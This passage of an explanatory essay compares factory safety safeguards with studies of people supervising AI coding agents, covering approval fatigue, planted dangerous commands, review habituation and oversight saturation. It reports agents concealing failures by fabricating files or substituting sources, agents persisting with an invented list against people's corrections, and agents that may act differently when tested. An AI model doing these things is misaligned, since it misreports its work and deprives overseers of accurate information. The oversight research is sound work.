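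Some researchers doubt that the trade-off applies to experts in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for it with trained operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study was not a proper test.

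The dispute is hard to resolve with the existing data. Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts, which is too few to show whether expertise makes a difference. None of the experiments gave people failure-exposure training. A plant that trains its operators with realistic failures might have a smaller trade-off than the laboratory experiments measured.

### Safeguards that work when nobody is watching

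An interlock is a device that makes a dangerous action physically or electrically impossible. On a moulding machine, for instance, it prevents the mould from closing while the safety gate is open. It works just as well when the operator is tired, distracted or new to the job.

Similar devices can protect the product. A fixture can be shaped so that a part with a missing corner won't fit, and a hard limit in the control software can stop an AI system from setting the mould temperature outside a safe range. Such limits catch only errors that engineers foresaw. The software will still accept a temperature that is within the range but wrong for today's material.

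Robots that work near people need a different kind of protection, because a fence would keep them apart. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, including tools and workpieces. The 2025 edition of the second part absorbed an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which describes four ways for people and robots to work together. The robot can stop whenever someone enters its space, or move only while a person guides it by hand. The other two methods let it keep working by itself with people nearby.

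One safeguard is to limit the robot's power and force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. ISO/TS 15066 gives limits for different parts of the body, based largely on when people begin to feel pain. For a hand trapped against a surface, the limit is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. But a robot that is harmless with a rubber gripper can be dangerous when it carries a sharp piece of sheet metal.

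The other is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. The minimum distance is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed and *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards them. *T*ᵣ is the time the system needs to react, *T*ₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and *B* is the distance it travels while braking. *C* is how far someone can reach into the area before the sensor detects them, and *Z* combines the uncertainties in the person's and the robot's positions.

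For example, a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the usual assumption, towards a robot moving at 1 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot stops in another 0.3.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot brakes | | 0.15 |
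| Reach before detection | | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty in both positions | | 0.10 |
| Minimum distance | | 1.19 |

If the robot moves at half the speed and stops in half the time, the required distance falls from 1.19 metres to about 0.79 metres. If it keeps its original speed but a software change raises the reaction time from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, the required distance grows to 1.71 metres. A robot still set to stop at 1.19 metres would look as safe as before, but a person could reach it while it was moving. Engineers therefore need to measure the stopping time again after any change to the robot, its load or its sensors.

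### How much credit an operator gets

Safety engineers in the process industries, such as oil and chemicals, set a numerical limit on how much a plant may rely on a person. They start with how often a dangerous fault occurs, then list the independent layers of protection that could stop it from causing an accident. A layer that fails one time in ten reduces the risk tenfold.

Plants usually credit an operator's response to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. This limit comes indirectly from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in these industries. Clause 9.3 of its 2016 edition lets a plant claim no more than a tenfold reduction for a layer of protection that depends on its ordinary control system, and most alarms run through that system. EEMUA's alarm guidance allows a larger claim only if engineers design the alarm itself as a safety system, and advises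 against ever claiming more than a hundredfold reduction for an operator's response.

Even a tenfold reduction requires an alarm that is independent of whatever caused the fault, so that a stuck sensor can't both cause the problem and hide it. The operator also needs a clear instruction and enough time to carry it out.

Suppose a cooling fault occurs once every ten years, and the plant wants such faults to cause a serious accident no more than once in 10,000 years, a thousandfold reduction. An automatic shut-off that fails one time in 100 provides a hundredfold reduction, and the operator provides the remaining tenfold reduction, so on paper the plant just meets its target.

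The illustrative catch rates from the previous section show how fragile that is. An operator who deals with 81% of faults fails on 19%, which reduces accidents only about fivefold. One who deals with 48% reduces them less than twofold, to about one in 1,900 years. Those rates were for spotting faults without an alarm, and operators should do better with a clear one. The operator's credit in the safety calculation stays at a tenfold reduction unless somebody tests the operator's response.

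A second alarm for the same operator doesn't reduce the chance of a missed response by another factor of ten, because whatever made the operator miss the first alarm is probably still there when the second sounds. If the operator fails to respond to one alarm 10% of the time, and the dependence between the two responses is 0.5, the formula given earlier gives a 55% chance of missing the second after missing the first. Together, the two alarms reduce the chance of a missed response about eighteenfold instead of a hundredfold.

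### How safeguards erode

A safeguard that needs no attention during a shift can still stop working over the years. An automatic shut-off valve may stick without anyone noticing until the day it has to close. If such failures happen at a constant rate *λ* and engineers test the valve every *T* years, the average chance that it fails when needed is roughly

*λT* / 2

If a valve has a hidden failure once every 50 years on average and is tested every year, the chance that it won't work when needed is 1%. If the plant lets the interval between tests stretch to five years because testing interrupts production, the chance rises to 5% for the same valve.

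People also disable safeguards deliberately. A survey published in 2006 by the federation of German accident insurers for industry estimated that people bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time, and that bypassing played a part in roughly a quarter of accidents at machines. These figures came from people's reports rather than inspections of every machine, and they are 20 years old, so they are only a rough guide to factories today.

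The reasons were mostly practical. With the guard out of the way, people could work faster, see the workpiece better, and set up the machine or clear faults more easily. Suppose stopping the machine, opening the guard and restarting takes 30 seconds, and an operator has to clear 40 jams a shift. Following the rules then takes 20 minutes a shift, which the operator can avoid by taping a spare magnet over the sensor. Discipline alone is unlikely to prevent that for long. A better remedy is to fix the cause of the jams, or to add a mode in which the machine moves slowly with the guard open and only while the operator holds down a button.

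Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave the best-known explanation of such changes in 1997. He described work as bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload, and accidents. Managers push work away from economic failure by demanding efficiency, and workers push it away from unacceptable workload by finding easier methods. Both pressures tend to move everyday practice towards the boundary where accidents happen.

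People can't easily see that boundary, because a well-protected plant has several safeguards. When someone bypasses one, usually nothing happens because the others still work, so the shortcut looks safe to the person who takes it. The cooling fault shows how two changes, made by different people for ordinary reasons, can combine.

| Operator fails to respond | Shut-off fails | Accident occurs once in |
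|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10,000 years |
| 52% | 1% | about 1,900 years |
| 10% | 5% | 2,000 years |
| 52% | 5% | about 380 years |

Investigators can misuse Rasmussen's model in the same way as complacency, by finding drift after every accident. But a plant can check the model's predictions that bypasses should become more common when production targets rise and less common when the safe method becomes quicker. It can count uses of override keys, overdue safety tests, and robot stops triggered by someone coming too close. If those stops suddenly become rare while people and robots are working as close together as before, an engineer should check whether someone has shortened the separation distance.

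## What studies of people supervising AI agents show

Most of the evidence on people supervising AI agents comes from programming, where agents are already widely used. A coding agent writes and changes code, runs commands and tests its own work, while a developer sets the task and decides what to accept. The developer can review the finished code, much as an inspector checks a part, and can also allow or refuse individual actions as the agent works, such as deleting a file.

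### Code that passes its tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. Participants had a coding agent write one function per task, and could hand it in only after it passed some automatic tests. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, failed the tests on another, and on the third passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements, which is called a silent failure. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

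In one task, the function had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent failures in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen how well their first three solutions did. The table tracks these failures through steps similar to looking, recognising and acting in the earlier catch-rate formula.

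| Step | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 33 of 36 | 32 of 35 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the failure | 15 of 36 | 20 of 35 |
| Recognised the failure from that evidence | 11 of 15 | 19 of 20 |
| Then fixed it | 9 of 11 | 17 of 19 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 of 36 | 18 of 35 |

Nearly everyone checked something, but many ran checks that could not have exposed the failure, such as asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In the second round, people checked about as often but were better at recognising a failure. Seeing their results may have made them more suspicious, or they may have had more practice. The experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone saw their results.

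In 79% of the cases where people left a silent failure in the code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the failure (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round). The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had caught it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the failure and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

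People with more programming skill fixed more silent failures. Beginners fixed 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed multi-step work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding agents' mistakes.

### The task after a visible failure

People fixed 12 of 24 silent failures (50%) that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when the agent completed one task correctly in between. This result is the most relevant to how oversight declines, because a single success may have been enough to undo the extra caution people showed after seeing the agent fail.

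The groups were very small: the 50% comes from 12 people and the 9.1% from six. Even if every task counts as independent evidence, the true rates could plausibly lie between 29% and 71% for the first group and between almost zero and 41% for the second. A test that allowed for repeated tasks by the same person gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. The tasks also differed in difficulty, with people fixing 8% of the silent failures in one and 75% in another, but the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for this.

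There are other reasons for caution. Overall, people did about as well on silent failures that came after a visible failure in the same round (40%) as on those that came before it (39%). The contrast appeared only when the researchers split the later failures into two groups. The reported numbers also disagree by one task, since 40% of the 35 later failures is 14 successes, but the two groups' successes, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the group of six people, that group's rate doubles to 18%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

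It also seems to conflict with the life-support experiment, where the extra checking after an early failure lasted the whole session. The reason may be that those students knew exactly which readings to open, while a suspicious programmer has to think of a test that would expose the problem. That takes more effort and may be easier to give up.

### Approving what an agent asks to do

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Approval fatigue is the tendency for people to read these requests less and less before approving them as the requests accumulate. It resembles alarm fatigue, because most requests, like most alarms, need no intervention.

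Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people click through permission requests by reflex.

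As with the override rate, a high approval rate alone does not prove that. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. A user who refuses 18 of the dangerous requests and 282 harmless ones approves 97%, and so does a user who refuses two dangerous requests and 298 harmless ones. A user who read every request and refused only the 20 dangerous ones would approve 99.8%. The comparison with plans doesn't prove it either, since people can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

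Anthropic therefore tried a form of seeded fault, an error planted to see whether people catch it. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that decides whether to block each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

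This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue so far, but it comes from a company explaining why it was making that classifier the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. The classifier itself missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped in Anthropic's earlier tests, and Anthropic warned against using it as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

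Many people have stopped answering an agent's permission requests one at a time. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports another Anthropic analysis. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

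These figures could mean that people grew careless, or that they sensibly moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds another explanation, that manual approval was the default setting and people changed it as they got to know the product. People who disliked the agent had also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. The figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

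### Fewer requests, but not more care

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that people are less likely to approve too much when they face fewer requests. Fewer requests should help if people approve too much because they face too many. The study's 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

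One group decided on every action. Another first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. The rule could be to allow the action, forbid it or ask each time.

| | Decided every action | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved, when the system asked | 40% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 60% | 40% |

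People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they decided little in advance, and they then approved most of what the system asked about. The comparison of approval rates isn't quite fair, because people who had forbidden a kind of action never saw requests for it. But the group with rules also blocked less overall. Perhaps setting rules made people feel the assistant was already under control.

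Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes. In the group that decided every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. The group blocked 68% of the other unrequested actions.

Even a person who reads an agent's request for approval may not understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. These reports can't be used to calculate how often approval fails, because nobody knows how many requests went well.

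### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to extend that care to agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not significant. Reviewing code can't make up for careless approvals, because a command may delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper, similarly argues against relying on output review alone.

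Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The survey can't establish cause and effect, and developers may misjudge their own habits.

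Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people vary their scrutiny according to the risk, the task's importance, their trust in the agent and how rushed they are. Much of this is sensible, but the researchers warn that a tool should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the requests.

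### Does review weaken over months?

Developers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which other people can comment on, approve or send back. Public records of pull requests let researchers follow the same reviewers for months, far longer than any laboratory session.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews that 400 people gave to AI agents' pull requests over seven months in 2025. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

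| | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The same projects became less likely to approve code written by people, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller, either. But only 52% of reviewers approved more in the second half of their reviews, while 28% approved less and the rest didn't change.

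Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern better than justified trust does, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. This is a weak argument, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during those months, and developers may have learned which tasks to give them. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

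Other field data show the opposite trend. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests from AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the 14% typical of human pull requests. Developers seem to have trusted the agents too much at first and then become more careful.

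Both findings could be right, because one concerns whether anybody reviews a change and the other concerns how reviewers behave. More changes might get a review while each review gets lighter. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Only that developer examined the result in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests.

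Studies disagree about how much discussion agents' pull requests attract. Agarwal and colleagues found that they attract less than human ones, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that they generally receive more comments, though fewer in later quarters. Developers' own accounts are also mixed. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time, and some said they had become less cautious while others said they now spent more time checking.

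### Several agents at once

One person can now run several agents at once, which limits how much of the agents' work anyone can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents that employees worked with interactively were putting in six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for staff in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week, or all of it if the agents' output doubled.

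Delays then put pressure on the person supervising. Agents waiting for human input caused 80% of delays in agent sessions, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Fortune's report on the same research. Developers can see work piling up when they read slowly, but they may see no harm from approving quickly. People in the gauge-monitoring experiments faced a similar imbalance and neglected the task where their neglect wasn't visible.

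*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers some evidence from the AI projects of 224 organisations. Pull requests from contributors who submitted unusually large numbers of them had the lowest review rate, below 30%. The researchers identified these contributors by volume alone, so some may not have been using agents. Comments per line of code fell for every group, including pull requests with no detected use of AI. That could mean reviewers had too much to read in general, or that AI wrote more of the code than the researchers could detect.

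None of these studies measured how many errors people miss as they supervise more agents. It is also unclear whether people can learn to supervise agents better. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes the value of training in supervision as an open question, though participants found its interface for supervising several coding agents helpful.

### How well the factory evidence carries over

These studies match the research on inspection and monitoring most closely on rare failures and silent ones. Inspectors miss a larger share of defects when defects are rarer. Similarly, Anthropic's testers, who faced one dangerous command among many harmless ones, caught it 13.6% of the time, whereas in Yan's experiment seven of 18 actions were unrequested, and people who decided on each action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so rarity alone can't explain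 the gap. In the programming experiment, passing tests had much the same effect as the green "OK" light in the gauge-monitoring experiments.

Recognising a failure seems to be harder with agents than on a production line. A moulding operator looks for the same few defects every day, but an agent's next mistake may be unlike any before it, so the developer must work out from the requirements what could be wrong. This may be why programming skill helped and familiarity with agents did not. It also makes skill decay more worrying, because if long use of agents weakens developers' ability to find errors, they could oversee agents less well even while paying full attention. Nobody has yet followed developers for long enough to find out whether this happens.

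Agents also change much faster than factory machines. A moulding machine may run for years with the same weaknesses, while the maker of a coding agent may replace the underlying model several times a year. A developer who checks less after an upgrade may be right to, or may be relying on experience with the previous model, as an operator might after a camera update. A plant can find out whether less checking is justified by measuring a sample of parts, but it can be difficult and expensive to establish whether a large change to a program is correct.

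The experiments are also very short. Yan's took about 11 minutes, and the six programming tasks probably took about an hour. Anthropic says Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so an hour is about 5% of one week's use. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) criticize most controlled studies of AI oversight for using artificial tasks and indirect measures. None of the agent studies described here varied only the pattern of the automation's reliability, which was the key step in the 1993 gauge experiment. The seven-month study of reviewers lasted long enough to show a slow decline, but it could not measure what share of errors reviewers caught, because the code had no known errors to check against.

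## Designing oversight for more capable agents

There are no long-term measurements of how many agent errors people catch, so anyone designing oversight today has to rely on results from factories. Factory work differs from overseeing agents in ways that make some of these results too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

### Where factory results mislead

| Feature | Factory machine | AI agent | What factory results probably do |
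|---|---|---|---|
| Known right answers | A gauge settles most disputes about a part | Tests settle some questions about code, but little can settle whether a long plan was the best one | Understate the problem, except where software can check the work |
| Failure patterns | The same few defects for years | Vary with the task and the model version | Understate how hard errors are to recognise, but may overstate complacency |
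| Pace | Fixed by the machine's cycle | Often faster than anyone can read | Understate the problem for live supervision, overstate it for work that can wait |
| Systems per person | Usually a few | Sometimes dozens, and agents can start other agents | Understate the problem |
| Reversibility | The plant can scrap a part or stop the line | A developer can restore old code but can't recall a leaked password | Understate the harm from irreversible actions, overstate it for the rest |
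| Adaptation to the overseer | Usually none | Developers may train the agent on people's reactions | Understate the problem |

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that agents do well in software partly because programs can check the results and errors show up quickly. Agents struggle most in fields such as law, where only a qualified practitioner can judge the work. Overseers will struggle in these fields too, so factory catch rates are likely to be most misleading there.

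Changing failure patterns could keep people alert. In the 1993 gauge experiment, people caught far more of the software's misses when its reliability kept changing than when it was constant. Someone who often sees an agent fail may stay more watchful than an operator beside a dependable camera. But only visible failures have this effect, and they will become rarer as agents improve.

The vigilance decrement is a smaller concern for reviewing finished work than for watching an agent as it deletes files, because pace matters less when the work can wait. A malfunction in the gauge experiment disappeared after ten seconds, whereas a finished program remains available until someone reads it.

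Extra tasks caused most of the misses in the gauge experiments, and each additional agent is an extra task. Groups of agents can also mislead an overseer in ways that a single machine can't. Reid and colleagues describe four agents organising an event together in 2025. One invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. An overseer might have taken the four agents' agreement as strong confirmation, even though all of them were relying on the same invention.

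An agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a welding robot does not.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to do their own work and also check what the agent does. To judge the agent's requests properly, they have to know the task well, keep track of the agent's plan and foresee what an action could lead to. But the agent has taken over the work that would keep those abilities in practice, and the stream of requests wears down the person's attention.

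This is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents, with the further claim that current products make the problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues say developers build agents to display their processing in long, fast-moving records and leave the user to find what matters. Users then take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do.

The claim that people lose attention has better support than the claim that they lose skill. Anthropic's planted commands and the seven-month study of code reviewers both suggest that people become less careful, although neither proves it. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about skill partly on self-reports and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. That evidence doesn't show that those people had become worse at judging essays.

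### When careless approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, a tired user who approves everything will reward bad work, and training may then favour whatever is easiest to approve.

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People approve less carefully as requests accumulate | Some: Anthropic's testers refused fewer planted commands later in a session, but different people saw the early and late ones |
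| Developers use approvals to train agents | Partial: training on human feedback is common, and companies evaluate agents by user reactions, but the paper documents no agent trained on careless approvals |
| Training favours work that is easy to approve | Indirect: people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them more |
| Work that is easy to approve gets less scrutiny | Indirect: people take fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy |
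| The whole loop repeats and gets worse | None: the paper presents it as a possibility |

A simple calculation shows why the loop is plausible. Suppose a developer rewards an agent each time someone approves its action. If overseers refuse a share *C* of wrong actions and a share *F* of correct ones, they approve correct actions more often than wrong ones by

(1 − *F*) − (1 − *C*) = *C* − *F*

With *F* at 1%, the gap is 80 percentage points when overseers catch 81% of errors, and 47 points when they catch 48%. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the gap is about 13 points. The agent then gains little approval by being right, so anything else that affects approval, such as a confident summary, matters more by comparison.

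The loop occurs only when people's approvals are an important part of training, and often they aren't. Reid and colleagues describe a common method in which a program checks whether the agent's result is correct, so a careless user can't distort the reward. The loop is therefore more likely in work without an automatic check. Developers are also replacing some human feedback with feedback from AI. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a further loss of human correction, but it would also limit the damage from careless approvals.

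The paper raises a related risk, that an agent could learn which failures its user is unlikely to notice. Researchers have found agents concealing failures by fabricating files or by substituting one source for another without saying so. The paper gives no evidence that agents have timed this concealment to moments when a particular user wasn't paying attention.

### The remedies and the objections

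Many of the remedies in the paper are familiar from factories, including breaks, rotation, planted errors, unaided practice and recording one's own view before seeing the machine's. Others are specific to agents:

- Before a high-stakes approval, the interface can ask the user what assumption the approval rests on.
- The agent can finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, so that the user can judge related actions as a whole.
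- A reviewer can compare the agent's summary of its work with the raw log.
- An organisation can stop people from overseeing work when they benefit from its approval.

The last of these would disrupt a lot of current practice, because the developer who gave an agent its task is often the only person who checks the result, and usually wants the task finished.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of these remedies. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder.

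They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while a plan is already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is only partly convincing, because developers seem to have adapted somewhat, and now leave far fewer of agents' pull requests unreviewed than they did in mid-2025.

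Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are needed, though others expect these to solve the problem. They point out that using an explanation takes the same attention and judgement that long use of AI wears down, and that an explanation can increase unwarranted trust. The radiologists who saw heatmaps, for example, followed more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

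A more radical objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, won't need overseers. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that agents serving people with conflicting needs will inevitably fail sometimes, and that laws and safety frameworks already require oversight. The legal requirement doesn't show that oversight works. A weaker objection is harder to dismiss, which is that as errors become rarer, checking every action stops being worth the effort unless a single error could be extremely harmful.

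### When agents produce more than people can review

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can keep up with. They warn that it can set in long before a failure reveals it.

Suppose a reviewer has 300 minutes a day for reviewing, and each agent asks for approval of 120 actions a day. A proper review takes two minutes and finds 80% of errors. If *M* is the minutes available, *A* the number of actions and *t* the minutes per review, the share of actions that can get a proper review is

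*M* / (*A* × *t*), up to a maximum of 100%

The catch rates below assume that the reviewer properly checks as many actions as possible, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread.

| Agents | Actions a day | Seconds available for each action | Share properly reviewed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 150 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 240 | 75 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 600 | 30 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 1,200 | 15 | 13% | 10% |
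| 20 | 2,400 | 7.5 | 6% | 5% |

This reviewer misses 90% of the errors that ten agents make, even though it never gets tired, careless or out of practice. Training or motivation would not fix that, because reviewing all 1,200 actions properly would take eight people.

Sorting the actions by risk helps much more. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 are expensive and hard to undo. Spending four minutes on each takes 240 minutes and leaves an hour to check 30 of the others at random. The reviewer now catches 80% of serious errors, or slightly more if the extra time helps. If the sorting software labels a tenth of the serious actions as routine, that rate falls to about 72%. The random checks help here by uncovering a mislabelled action roughly once a week.

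Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. This is sensible because otherwise the reviewer keeps up by reading less, and nobody notices. But the recommendation is untested, and it will be unpopular because managers notice idle agents more easily than missed errors.

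They also suggest a way to measure how many errors reviewers miss because of their workload. A team re-evaluates a sample of past decisions with plenty of time and compares the results with what reviewers caught under normal pressure. This does not reveal errors that are hard to spot even with unlimited time.

### Rules for giving agents more freedom

An organisation should let an agent do more only when it has measured how well people catch that agent's errors. If an agent takes *N* actions of some kind in a year, and a share *p* of them are wrong, the number of errors that get through is

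*N* × *p* × (1 − *C*)

If an agent takes 6,000 actions a year, one in 1,000 of them is wrong, and its overseers catch 81% of the errors, about 1.1 errors a year get through. If the catch rate falls to 48%, the number rises to 3.1. To return to 1.1 without improving the agent or its overseers, the organisation would have to cut the agent's actions to about 2,200 a year.

The measurement also needs enough planted errors. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, and a cautious organisation would plan for 58%. It should measure again whenever the agent's underlying model changes. Hospitals and Anthropic have shown that planting errors in people's work is practical. Nobody has tested whether tying an agent's permissions to the results prevents harm.

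Safety calculations should give human approval little credit. If overseers catch a share *C* of errors, the number that get through falls by a factor of 1/(1 − *C*). Process plants credit an operator with a tenfold reduction, which requires a catch rate of 90%. Catch rates in the agent experiments were much lower.

| What people had to catch | Catch rate | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 13.6% | 1.2-fold |
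| Silent failures in code, second round (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 51.4% | 2.1-fold |
| Unrequested actions, deciding on every one (Yan) | 60% | 2.5-fold |

These were artificial tasks with little at stake, so people may do better in real work. But an organisation without its own measurements has little basis for claiming even a twofold reduction.

Reviewers should focus on a few consequential decisions, as the workload calculation implies and evidence on rare targets supports. Suppose 20 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, or one in 500. If automatic rules settle most requests and pass on 500 that include 18 of the dangerous ones, about one in 28 of the requests the reviewer sees is dangerous. People generally find a larger share of targets when targets are more common. But two dangerous requests never reach the reviewer, and reviewers with fewer requests won't necessarily use the extra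 time to be careful. Yan's participants approved a larger share of requests when they had fewer to review.

People also need to keep doing some of the work themselves. There is strong evidence that people lose procedural skills they don't practise, and the experiments with programmers suggest that newcomers learn less when AI does the work. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a proportion of decisions for people, though nobody knows how much practice is enough. A software team could, for instance, do one task in 20 without an agent, and have reviewers look for a planted error before they read the agent's explanation.

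Finally, organisations should add protections that don't depend on a person staying alert. They can keep backups, cap an agent's spending, limit which files it can reach and impose a delay before anything irreversible. For groups of agents, Reid and colleagues recommend checking an agent's authority at every sensitive action instead of once at the start. An agent that delegates work should pass on narrower permissions than its own, and shutting it down should also stop any agents it has started. Like interlocks on a machine, these protections need regular testing and don't cover dangers that nobody foresaw.

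### Should software do the monitoring?

On the limited evidence available, software is much better than people at routine approvals. Suppose agents issue 1,000 dangerous commands like the ones Anthropic planted. At the rates it measured, people alone would let through 864 and its classifier alone would let through 110. If people also checked the commands the classifier passed, and caught the usual 13.6%, 95 would get through. Removing the people would add only 15 misses per 1,000 and free all their time for other decisions. Software can also read every action of every agent. Reid and colleagues accept automatic decisions for low-risk, reversible actions, but want people to review actions that are novel or have serious effects.

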